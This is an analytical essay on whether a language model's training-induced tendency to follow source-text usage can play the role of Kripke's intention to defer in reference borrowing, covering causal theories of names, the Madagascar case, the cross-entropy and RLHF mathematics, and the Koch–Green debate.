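# Whether a learned disposition to follow source usage can replace the intention to defer

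## Kripke's intention condition and the job it does

In the philosophy of language, reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Aristotle" refers to a Greek philosopher, and people today can use the name to talk about him without having met him. They learned it from others who already used it, who had learned it the same way. This is called reference borrowing. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures first published in 1972, the American philosopher Saul Kripke held that borrowing takes more than hearing a name and repeating it. The learner must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. This report calls that a deferential intention.

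Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, also learn names from others who use them. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and the trained model then produces names that occurred there. Many philosophers deny that such a program has intentions, but it does have a learned tendency to use words as its source texts use them. Can that tendency replace the intention to defer, or even count as one? If "Aristotle" in a model's output refers to nobody, then a sentence that seems to describe Aristotle's teaching is neither true nor false of him, even if it reads like biography.

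### Descriptions and causal chains

An older account of names, which Kripke traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, relies on descriptions. Speakers associate a name with a description, such as "the man who first denounced Catiline" for "Cicero", and the name refers to whatever fits the description. Later versions use a cluster of descriptions, some of which may count more than others, and the name refers to whoever satisfies most of the cluster. The account is appealing because it explains how a speaker can single out one person among everyone who has ever lived. The speaker knows something that is true only of that person.

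But speakers often know nothing that singles out the person they are naming. Many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something of the kind, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet Kripke thought it plain that they use "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. A speaker's description can also fit the wrong person. Suppose a speaker has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but the proof was actually the work of a man called Schmidt, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The description fits Schmidt, but on Kripke's view the speaker who says "Gödel" is still talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

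Koch (2025) gives a modern case of the same sort in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, which defends the view that language models' words refer. Martha has lived for years without access to the news and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat the claim, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. In each case she is talking about Obama. The only thing she has been told about him is false, so no description in her head can tie her word to him.

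One could try to rescue the account with a description that relies on other people's usage, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem" for "Gödel". Kripke replied that if everyone in the community fixed the name this way, the procedure would be circular and nobody would refer to anyone. Peter Strawson had suggested something better, that a speaker may mean "the man Jones calls 'Gödel'". But people forget or misremember where they heard a name. Kripke imagined a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but who later comes to think he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's description, the speaker would refer to the spy. Kripke held that he refers to the orator, because reference depends on where the name actually came from, not where the speaker believes it came from.

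In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and talk about the baby to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. A later speaker refers to the person named because a series of uses, each learned from an earlier one, connects the two. This series is a causal chain, and Kripke calls the event that starts it a baptism. He offered this account as a better picture of naming, and expressly not as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

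Some descriptivists still defend their view by arguing that a speaker could fix a name's reference with the description "whoever the people I got it from call by this name". Kripke discussed this idea in the notes he added to *Naming and Necessity*, and he did not think it was a real gain. It would occur only to someone who had already mastered his theory, and that theory already includes the speaker's intention to refer to the same thing as the people who supplied the name.

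### The aardvark

The theory needs an intention because a causal connection is not enough to fix what a name refers to. A chain of uses may well run from the children's name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet the children are probably not talking about the saint. Kripke wrote that the receiver of a name must intend, when learning it, to use it with the same reference as "the man from whom he heard ...". In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon", likes it, and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

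The owner of the aardvark got the name "Napoleon" from people who were talking about the Emperor of the French, so the causal history of his use leads back to the Emperor. If he passes the aardvark's name on to friends, their uses have such a history too. Kripke granted this in a footnote and said only that the connection is "not one of the required type". The intention separates the required type from the rest. Gareth Evans, the theory's best-known early critic, called a transmission that meets the condition a "reference-preserving link", and Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, keeps the phrase for whatever is needed beyond mere causation.

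Kripke noted that his sketch takes the notion of intending to use the same reference "as a given", and he did not claim to explain reference in other terms. That matters for anyone who wants to replace the intention with something else, because the intention's content itself concerns reference.

### Madagascar

The phrase "reference-preserving link" comes from a 1973 paper by Evans, whose main example seems to show that such links do not always preserve reference. "Madagascar", or some earlier form of the word, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, misunderstood them, and took it for the name of an island. In Michaelson's slightly simplified version, Polo always intends to use the name for whatever place the sailors used it for. His *Travels* pass on the name together with the mistaken belief, and his readers likewise intend to use the name as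 he did. So every link from the mainland to the present satisfies Kripke's condition. If meeting the condition were enough, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island.

The actual history is more complicated. Polo never saw the island, and by Michaelson's account no European could even have thought about it until around 1500, when the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon it off course. Dias and his crew first called it Saint Lawrence, although their maps probably showed a large island labelled "Madagascar" somewhere off that coast. The label was applied to this particular island some time later. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. The philosophical point still holds, because it requires only a change of reference that nobody intended.

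Kripke answered in the added notes to *Naming and Necessity* that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the older intention to preserve reference. He reasoned that people use names to communicate, and for that purpose it is normally best to use a name as one received it. Once a whole community uses "Madagascar" to talk about an island, taking the name to refer to the island serves that purpose better than following a distant link to native usage. He left the details for further work. Some of them came out in a discussion published in 1974, which Noonan quotes at length in *The Problem of Reference Change*. In the example given there, a speaker sees a man raking leaves, takes him for Smith, and says that Smith is raking the leaves, when the man is Jones. The speaker's general intention is to use "Smith" as a name for Smith, while the specific intention is to talk about the man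 in front of them. Usually such a mistake is temporary. If a community keeps making it, the specific intention can become habitual and replace the old general intention, and then it is no longer right to trace the chain back past the point where that happened.

Michael Dummett objected that the theory is safe only if it requires a *successful* intention to preserve reference at each link, and that it is trivial that such an intention preserves reference. Kripke replied that the Madagascar speakers had two conflicting intentions, rather than simply failing in one. Noonan doubts that this fully explains the case. He thinks Kripke still has to explain why "Madagascar" came to refer to the island while "Gödel" does not come to refer to Schmidt.

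Whichever side of that dispute is right, the case shows that an intention to defer is not enough to keep a word's reference fixed over a long chain. Cappelen and Deutsch add in *Reference without Deference* that the case gives no support to the idea that the intention is necessary either, because nobody in the story lacked it. Polo was confused about what the sailors meant but had no wish to depart from it. By the same standard, if a language model's words drifted in reference over many generations of text without anything in the model aiming at a change, this would not show that the model lacked something human borrowers have.

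### Readings of the condition

Philosophers have interpreted Kripke's short sentence about the receiver of a name in several ways, which Koch sorts out in an excursus.

The speaker's intention could be of two kinds. She might intend to refer to a particular person she already has in mind, who is in fact the person the others refer to. Philosophers call this a *de re* intention (Latin for "about the thing"). Or she might intend to refer to whoever the others refer to, without having any idea who that is, which is a *de dicto* intention ("about what is said"). The *de re* version fits badly with Kripke's case against descriptions, which was that people can refer to someone without knowing who it is. Requiring speakers to have the right person in mind would bring back the demand for knowledge that he rejected.

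Another question is whether the speaker must intend to follow the people she learned the name from, or whether it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently from them. Noonan leans toward the weaker reading when he says that preservation of reference requires "at least an absence of an intention to change reference".

The requirement could apply when the speaker learns the name, or every time she uses it. Michael Devitt (2011), in *Deference and the Use Theory*, emphasizes the words "when he learns it" and charges John Searle with misreading the passage as a condition on every use. Michaelson also doubts that Kripke meant it to apply to every use. Such a condition is not very plausible anyway, because, as Koch observes, people mostly produce names automatically, without thinking about how anyone else uses them.

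Martha's case shows how much the readings differ. Suppose she hears "Barack Obama" on Monday and repeats the conspiracy theorist's claim to a neighbour on Friday, thinking only about the scandal and not about the name. In one version, she took up the name on Monday intending to use it for whoever the theorist was talking about. In the other, she simply remembered the name and has never had any intention about how to use it, either to follow his usage or to depart from it.

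| What the condition requires | Martha intended on Monday to follow the speaker | The name simply stuck |
|---|---|---|
| On learning the name, an intention to refer to a particular person she has in mind | Not met | Not met |
| On learning the name, an intention to refer to whoever the speaker refers to | Met | Not met |
| The same intention again at each use | Not met on Friday | Not met on Friday |
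| No intention to use the name differently | Met | Met |

Suppose the Martha who did intend to follow the speaker buys a goat the next month and names it "Barack Obama". A requirement that applied only at the moment of learning would still be met, since she had the right intention that Monday. Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal have raised this kind of objection against Devitt, arguing that a speaker can give a word a new reference later. Koch agrees that she can, but denies that this counts against his position or Devitt's. A later intention to depart from others' usage is enough to change the reference, but it does not follow that she must keep renewing the intention to follow them. He therefore settles on a mixed reading for human speakers, which requires a positive *de dicto* intention at the time of learning and only the absence of a conflicting intention from then on.

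If language models have no intentions, they are in the position of the Martha in whom the name simply stuck, or in a more extreme version of it. On the negative reading, which requires only that a speaker have no conflicting intentions, both she and the models meet the condition. Meeting it does not show that the models refer, because a machine that strings letters together at random has no conflicting intentions either, and nobody would suppose it had referred to Barack Obama if it happened to print "Barack Obama". Whatever one says about later uses, something has to connect a speaker to the chain in the first place, and the mere absence of an intention cannot do that.

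Cappelen and Deutsch agree that a connection is needed but deny that it has to include a positive intention. Their example is Alfred the Anarchist, who asks his neighbour about the noise at night and is told that they have a newborn, Alpha, who often wakes up. Alfred has read Kripke, defers to nobody, and has trained himself not to form the intention Kripke described when he hears a new name. He still goes around saying that he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, and Cappelen and Deutsch take it as clear that he is talking about Alpha. They add a fictional "N. Chomsky", who thinks the notion of reference is incoherent and so never intends to use a word with the same reference as anybody else.

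These cases are some evidence, but Alfred's is weaker than it looks. He can identify Alpha as the baby who screams next door, so he could be referring to her by that description even if he had borrowed nothing. A purer test would give him a name and no other way to identify its bearer, as with Martha. The "N. Chomsky" case is harder to set aside. Somebody who rejects the philosopher's word "reference" may still mean to talk about whoever his friends are talking about, and one could say that the deferential intention was never more than this. But then the intention requires very little, and it is no longer obvious how much it adds to a settled habit of going along with other speakers.

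### What the condition is for

The readings are hard to choose between, so it may help to ask what an ordinary case of borrowing would lack without the intention. It would lack three things, and any proposed replacement must supply them.

Many people can share a name, so a borrower has to join one particular chain of use. In Kripke's example, the same name leads to an orator by way of Smith and to a spy by way of Jones. The sound of the name doesn't determine which chain a speaker has joined. An intention to defer does, because it is directed at the use from which she learned the name, even if she misremembers the source. Kripke also describes a teacher who tells his class that George Smith squared the circle. The teacher chose the name arbitrarily, but it happens to be his neighbour's. A causal chain runs from the pupils to the neighbour, yet Kripke doubted, though he was not sure, that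 they had acquired any belief about him. A replacement for the intention would have to be just as selective among uses that are spelled alike.

Later uses of a name then have to keep the same reference as earlier ones, though what people say about the bearer may change completely. Kripke's reason, in the 1974 discussion that Noonan quotes, is that we use names to talk to each other, so we have "a strong bias in favour of keeping the referent fixed" even when our beliefs turn out to be wrong. If the Gödel fraud came to light, speakers would stop calling Gödel the author of the theorem but would still call him "Gödel". A replacement for the intention would therefore have to keep a speaker referring to the same person even when she changed what she said about him, and a disposition to repeat the same sentences would not be enough.

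The condition also has to exclude deliberate renaming. The aardvark's owner has a causal link to talk about the Emperor, and he may use the name consistently from the day he gives it to his pet, but he doesn't aim to follow the people he heard it from. Koch reads the condition as a way of excluding speakers who knowingly deviate from standard usage. There are two ways to rule out such deviation: speakers who follow their sources might have some state that speakers who rename lack, or speakers might be unable to rename at all. The inability requires less, but it rules out renaming only while it lasts. A speaker who can take on a new use of an old name needs something that distinguishes the new use from the old.

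Even on Cappelen and Deutsch's view, something must still do this job. They hold that causal relations among speakers, rather than an intention, join the chains, and they allow that an overriding intention to rename may sometimes shift a reference.

Kripke's condition does not guarantee that reference will survive along the whole chain, as the Madagascar case shows. It also does not require knowledge of the bearer, as Martha's case shows, or much self-awareness. On Devitt's account, a speaker need not know who lent her the name, or even that she borrowed it, and need not have any thoughts about the word at all. It would be wrong to hold a language model to a higher standard.

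### Two theses about a learned disposition

In a language model, the candidate to replace the intention to defer is a tracking disposition. This is a learned tendency for the model's use of a word to vary with source usage, which is how the texts it learned from use the word, and to be corrected toward that usage. The first part, covariation, means that if the source texts had used the word differently, the model would have used it differently to match. The second part, correction, means that either the training process or the trained model itself reduces departures from source usage.

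A philosopher may make two different claims about such a disposition. According to the substitution thesis, it does the job of a deferential intention without being one. Someone who holds this can agree with the sceptics that models have no minds and intend nothing, and still say that a model's words refer. According to the identity thesis, a tracking disposition that is rich enough is a deferential intention. This is a claim about intentions as much as about models. It fits the view that a state is an intention because of its functional role, meaning what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states.

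A proof that language models have no intentions would refute the identity thesis but not the substitution thesis. Showing that a tracking disposition cannot distinguish one George Smith from another, or a use of "Napoleon" for the Emperor from a use for an aardvark, would count against both, because a state that fails to do the work of a deferential intention is unlikely to be one. Showing that the disposition can do this work would establish only the substitution thesis. The identity thesis would also require showing that intending to follow other speakers involves nothing more than doing what such an intention does.

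## How training ties a model's words to its source texts

Both theses concern a disposition that comes from training, so they depend largely on how training affects a model's use of a word. The core procedure is simple enough to state exactly, and it explains in what sense training corrects a model toward its source texts and why that correction stops when training ends.

### Predicting the next token

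A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common name may be one token and a rare name several. Given a passage, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. These probabilities depend on the whole passage and on the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network (billions of them in a large model). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a series of layers, each with an internal state for every position in the text, in which later positions can draw on earlier ones. The score for "island" after "Madagascar is a large" may therefore depend on a word three paragraphs back.

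In pretraining, developers start with random weights and run the model over a huge body of existing text. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the token that comes next and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six openly released models, treats a document as a dataset in which every token is "a label for the context before it". Four of the six models were trained on 22 trillion tokens. These labels record only which words follow which others, and none of them connects "Madagascar" with a place in the Indian Ocean.

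Other language models wrote some of the source texts. They generated about 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data, and the team left most of this text unchecked. A model that learns "Aristotle" partly from such text borrows the name from other models as well as from people. If those models' words refer, the causal chain just has extra links, but if they don't, the new model has to get its connection to Aristotle from the text that people wrote.

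The simplest way to predict the next word is to count. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes a predictor that looks up every word that ever followed "Sherlock Holmes" in its corpus and picks one with probability proportional to its count, so its usage matches its source by design. But counting fails for longer passages, because most sentences never recur. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "I was born in Yokohama and went to a high school in Tokyo". A web search in December 2023 found no exact match, although Yokohama has almost four million inhabitants and Tokyo has more than 400 high schools. A language model therefore has to estimate probabilities for a new sentence from what it learned from similar ones.

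### The loss and its gradient

Developers measure how badly a model predicts with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Take a single context, such as "Madagascar is a large". Let q(v) be the share of cases in which token v comes next in the source texts, and p(v) the probability the model gives it. The loss for this context is

L = −Σ q(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is equal to

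L = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)].

The first sum depends only on the texts, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this result for the true distribution of a corpus, and *LLM Biases* (2026) proves it for raw counts.

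Training reaches lower loss by small steps, and the gradient gives their direction. Write z(v) for the model's score for token v. The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u), where the sum in the denominator again runs over the whole vocabulary. Substituting this into the loss gives

L = −Σ q(v) z(v) + log Σ exp z(u),

and differentiating with respect to one score leaves

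∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − q(v).

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) gives the same derivation. The gradient on each token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's observed frequency. A training step moves the score in the opposite direction, so the score rises if the probability is below the frequency, falls if it is above, and doesn't change if the two are equal.

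Suppose the vocabulary contains only "island" and "country". The source texts continue "Madagascar is a large" with "island" 90% of the time, and the model gives "island" a probability of 60%. The gradient for each word's score is the model's probability minus the word's frequency in the texts, which is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for "island" and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 for "country". A step of size 1 raises the score of "island" by 0.3 and lowers the score of "country" by 0.3, so the gap between them widens by 0.6. This multiplies the odds of "island" by e^0.6, or about 1.82, raising them from 1.5 to 2.73 and the probability to about 73%. A second step raises the probability to 79% and a third to 83%, with each correction smaller than the last because less error remains. If the model had started at 99%, the gradient for "island" would have been +0.09 and the step would have lowered its probability. Training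 therefore pushes the model toward the proportions in its texts, not just toward the most common word.

In real training, the model processes one occurrence at a time, and each has just one next token. When that token is "island", the gradient on its score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. When it is "country", the gradient on the score of "island" is +0.6, and the step takes the model further from 90%. With nine occurrences of "island" for every one of "country", the gradient averages −0.3, the figure above. Teoh treats the difference between a single occurrence and the true frequency as sampling noise that averages zero. Training therefore corrects the model toward source usage only on average, and an individual step may do the opposite.

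The example also simplifies training by changing the scores directly. Developers actually change the weights, which also produce the scores in every other context, so a step prompted by a sentence about Madagascar slightly alters what the model predicts about Mauritius. No actual model reaches the minimum for every context, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to still expect a rougher match. If a model's more confident predictions were too confident overall, scaling them down would lower the loss, and training tends to make such simple improvements.

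Many current models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, also learn to predict tokens further ahead. This makes little difference here because, as Teoh shows, the gradient for those predictions has the same form and the target is still whatever the text contains.

Training text also contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models may reproduce them. As the Gödel case showed, such mistakes don't rule out reference borrowing.

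### A twin trained on exchanged names

Suppose someone swaps the names "Cicero" and "Catiline" throughout a model's training corpus and trains a second model on the result in the same way. The first model's use of the two names covaries with source usage if the second model swaps them too. Asked who denounced whom in the Roman Senate, the first model would answer that Cicero denounced Catiline, and the second that Catiline denounced Cicero. Both would be following their sources, because the orator is called "Catiline" throughout the second model's texts.

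Before training, nothing in the network connects a token with its spelling or with any person. A row of numbers in one table represents the token as input, and a row in another is used to compute its score as output. Sahasrabudhe (2025) proves in *Reversal Invariance* that if two tokens' rows are swapped in both tables, the model assigns the same probabilities as before, with the tokens swapped. So every set of weights that fits the original corpus has a counterpart that fits the twin's corpus equally well.

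The existence of a counterpart does not show that training would find it, but training would find it if the twin started from the original's initial weights with the two names' rows exchanged and went through the same texts in the same order. The twin's first gradient would then be the original's with those rows exchanged, and so would its first update and every later one. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) proves a version of this for gradients in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) finds that training preserves such symmetries when the data and the starting weights have them. A twin with its own random starting weights would differ somewhat from the exchanged original, as any two training runs on the same corpus do.

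Exchanging real names is less exact, because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "Catiline" into pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Exchanging the names is then no longer the same as exchanging two rows. Derived words like "Ciceronian" would also need changing. In a small experiment, *DATE-LM* (2025) consistently replaced one entity with another in half of the training examples about it, and the model picked up some of the substitutions.

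Because the loss compares probabilities with frequencies in each context, a change in the source texts can affect some predictions more than others. Swapping the names only in texts about wartime espionage should change the predictions about "Cicero" the German spy far more than those about the orator. This selectivity depends on the surrounding words. When nothing in a passage indicates which George Smith it is about, the loss is lowest if the model mixes the frequencies for all of them, whereas a person can intend to follow one particular speaker without such a clue.

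The twin test is also easy to pass. The counting predictor, with its table of words that follow "Sherlock Holmes", would pass it perfectly within the contexts it has recorded. Covariation shows that a model's usage depends on its sources in the right way, unlike the output of the machine that prints random letters. Whether anything corrects the usage when it departs from those sources is a separate question.

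### Where correction happens

During training, the developers' software compares the model's prediction with the source text and corrects the weights as the gradient describes. The model makes the prediction but does not look up how the text continues. The correction ends when the software stops updating the weights.

A finished model can also change its answer in response to its prompt (the text it receives as input) or a document it looks up, without any change to its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training a fact into a model with putting the fact in the original model's prompt. If a user points out that the model has confused two Roman politicians, and the model changes its usage for the rest of the conversation, the correction comes from the prompt. The model is then following the text in front of it, which may not agree with the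 training texts. Suppose a user explains in the prompt that "Napoleon" is the name of an aardvark in their household. A model that goes along with this has departed from the usage it learned in training, much as Kripke's pet owner did, although it is following the user. In a new conversation without that explanation, it would return to its earlier usage.

Developers may also retrain the model. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes how models go out of date once training ends, and studies updating them by further pretraining on newer text. If a city changes its name, a model trained beforehand will keep using the old name until someone retrains it or puts the new one in its prompt. Developers who retrain it may well intend to bring its usage into line with that of other speakers, but that intention belongs to the developers rather than the model.

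| Where correction happens | What changes | Toward which usage | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | The training texts | Until later training undoes it |
| Prompt or retrieved document | The answers, with the weights fixed | The text at hand | While that text is in the input |
| Retraining by developers | The weights | Whatever texts or scores they choose | Until later training undoes it |

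Training corrects a model toward its source texts, but a model with fixed weights no longer makes such corrections. Suppose someone alters the weights after training so that the probability of "island" after a given phrase falls from 90% to 60%. During training, the next updates would have pushed it back up. The finished model will keep giving "island" 60%, however many times it produces the phrase, because its output is no longer compared with the source texts. On the usual picture of human borrowers, by contrast, someone who finds that she has been misusing a friend's word can check with the friend and change how she uses it.

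The trained model might still have learned to correct itself. Its training texts contain many examples of people admitting that they mixed up two names, and it could have picked up the habit of checking and revising its own usage. But this would be a further disposition of the trained model, and one would have to test for it because the formula for the gradient doesn't establish it.

Developers normally keep a released model's weights fixed, though this isn't technically necessary. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for released models to go on learning, explains that safety reviews, benchmark reports and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights means losing the certification. A model that kept updating its weights on what people around it wrote would receive the first kind of correction while in use. It would still matter whether the new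 text was better evidence of the usage the model had borrowed or merely more recent.

### Post-training as a rival target

Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, describes such a model as continuing a user's text rather than answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, now usually in several rounds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. The loss is normally still cross-entropy, so the gradient is still probability minus frequency, but the frequencies now come from the examples. If the examples use a name differently from the original corpus, training moves the model toward the examples' usage.

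Other methods replace the text with a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, people rank the model's answers, a separate reward model is trained on the rankings to predict such preferences, and its scores guide changes to the language model's weights. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, such as whether a calculation is right or code passes its tests.

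Developers combine these training methods in different ways. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training of the Olmo 3 models, which go through fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Mellum 2's developers used only programmatic checks in the reinforcement learning stage, because a program could check the answer to every task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then training a single model to match their output, so the usage matched in that last stage is again that of other models.

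A score introduces a second target alongside source usage. In the standard form of learning from human feedback, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, training raises the expected reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. With r(y) for the reward of an answer y and β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

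p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. Go back to the model that has learned to write "island" 90% of the time and "country" 10%. If raters' preferences give "country" a reward 1 point higher and β is 1, the optimum for "island" drops to about 77%. If β is 0.5, it drops to about 55%. The source texts haven't changed, and the model before this stage matched them exactly. The penalty preserves some of the match, but only indirectly, by holding the model near an earlier version of itself.

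The two targets often agree. A program that checks an answer against "Gödel" rewards the usual use of the name. A program that checks only the final number in a calculation gives the same score to any wording of the steps that leads to the right number. Sometimes a score favours a departure from the source texts. Kalai and colleagues point out that many tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score, even though careful writers often admit that they don't know. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) accordingly predicts that a model's confidence will match its accuracy after training with cross-entropy, but finds no theoretical reason to expect the match to survive preference training or training with verifiable rewards.

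*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a training reward changed models' use of a single word. OpenAI had trained some of its models with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, and the reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit spread to answers given without the personality setting. Some of the answers that mentioned goblins then went into later fine-tuning data, where cross-entropy training would reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, which is correction by retraining. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for its coding tool instead. Neither remedy came from the model noticing that it used "goblin" more than other speakers do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) links preference training to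 a similar rise in words such as "nuanced".

These cases are weaker evidence against a tracking disposition than they may seem. A model that mentions goblins too often presumably still uses the word for goblins, just as a person who overuses a favourite word hasn't given it a new meaning. Cross-entropy measures frequency, while a deferential intention concerns reference, and a model may depart from its sources in frequency but not in reference. The reverse could also happen if a few post-training examples taught a model to use "Napoleon" for an aardvark in one setting, with hardly any effect on how often the name occurs. A defender of either thesis therefore needs a measure of source usage that reflects what speakers use a word for, which the training loss alone does not provide.

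Post-training may also leave much of what pretraining taught intact. Laubrock finds that post-training changes how a model turns its internal states into answers, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. An answer that departs from source usage is then weak evidence that the model no longer encodes that usage.

Usage in the sources can also become more like the model's. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Developers will train later models partly on what those speakers say and write. A later model's usage may then match its source texts closely, partly because an earlier model changed how people talk.

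## The view that training does the intention's work

Training makes a model's use of a name depend on its source texts, without any intention in the model. Koch argues that this dependence is enough for the names in a model's output to refer. He therefore defends the substitution thesis. He doesn't need the identity thesis, because he assumes that models have no intentions.

### Koch's argument

Koch limits his claim to semantic reference, which is what a name stands for in the language. Speaker's reference is what a particular person means to talk about when using the name. In the case of the man raking leaves, "Smith" stands for Smith, although the speaker is talking about Jones. Koch argues that names in a model's output have semantic reference and stand for the same things as in human use. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anyone.

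He begins by assuming that language models have no mental states. He doesn't try to prove this, and he points out that his conclusion would be easier to reach if they did have them.

A name must first acquire a bearer, and then speakers must pass it on. A model can't point to a baby and name it, though Koch thinks it could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. But most of the names that interest him are already in use, so he asks whether the model has borrowed them. The people who wrote its training texts belong to causal chains that lead back to Obama or Aristotle. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has objected that nothing on the model's side connects it to those chains, because it doesn't repeat names intentionally.

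Koch's answer relies on his mixed reading of Kripke's condition, on which a speaker needs an intention to defer only when she learns a name. He holds that this intention matters because it secures continuity between other people's use and her own. Koch argues that a model's design secures this continuity, because developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Afterwards the model need only lack conflicting intentions, which it does because it has no intentions at all.

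Koch thinks Kripke could accept this, because Kripke wanted to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from established usage, and developers build language models so that departures cannot occur. Koch adds in a note that this is contingent, since developers could train a system to deviate, but says next-token training guarantees the continuity he needs.

A stone also lacks conflicting intentions, so Koch's argument depends almost entirely on the claim about design, which can be read in two ways. It could mean that a model writes "Cicero" where its sources would have written it, which training does bring about, at least roughly. Or it could mean that the model uses the name with the same reference as its sources, which is what Koch wants to prove. To get from the first reading to the second, he needs another premise, most naturally that a use derived from an earlier use keeps its reference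 unless something diverts it. This is plausible for people, but in Kripke's picture people's intention to follow one another is part of what preserves the reference. A sceptic can therefore accept everything about how training works and still deny that the premise holds for models.

Koch also tries to make his conclusion independent of Kripke's version of the causal theory. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it, which explains how "Madagascar" could change its reference while everybody tried to follow everybody else. Evans had beliefs and similar states in mind, but Koch suggests that in a model, statistics about the words surrounding a name could take their place. The name would then refer to the main source of information for the people who wrote the training texts, so a model trained on modern texts would use "Madagascar"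 for the island. Koch extends the argument to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", because Kripke thought that speakers pass these on much as they do names.

### Green's objections

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green (2025) agrees that names in a model's output refer, but he thinks Koch argues for this in a needlessly controversial way. He objects to the phrase "just the same way" on two grounds. First, a model learns during training to represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers, based on the statistics of a large corpus. People don't appear to learn words like this, and Green thinks Koch would need a psychological theory on which they do. Second, models can't do everything with words that people can. A source text may record somebody looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a model without perception cannot do. Other texts record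 apologies and warnings, and Koch doesn't claim that models can apologize or warn.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he never meant that people and models process words alike. Developers design a model to reproduce what people do with words, and it may do so by quite different means. He answers the second objection by pointing out that causal theories were meant to explain how people can refer to things they have never perceived. He adds that someone unable to apologize or give warnings could still use a name.

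Both replies succeed, but they narrow the original claim. The model has to continue its sources' particular practice of using a name, but it doesn't have to process words as people do or perform all the acts that people perform. Koch adds that people's intentions matter because people are free agents who can choose whether to continue a practice. He argues that models lack this freedom and simply continue the practices in their training data. This argument depends on his earlier claim that a model cannot depart from those practices.

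Green also raises a point about later uses of a name, which Koch's reply overlooks. Koch had considered requiring an explicit intention at each use but settled for the absence of a conflicting one. Green thinks a speaker needs at least an implicit intention whenever she uses a name, like the intentions that guide people when they walk or eat. If a woman said "Barack Obama" several times and then told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would be less confident that she had been talking about Obama.

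Her remark is so odd that it may be evidence of something else, such as that she was reciting words to test a microphone. So the case isn't decisive against Koch. But if Green is right, whatever replaces the intention must be at work each time the model produces a name. Training that ended months ago could be at work then only through something it left in the model.

### Austin's phatic act

Green's own argument uses an idea from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. A person performs a phatic act when they utter words as words of a certain language, with its grammar. Green might say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means but with some grasp that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. On his account, "Mbwa" still refers to dogs when he says it. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar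 had no influence on how it fell. Models are plainly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His argument also covers words like "all" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming something.

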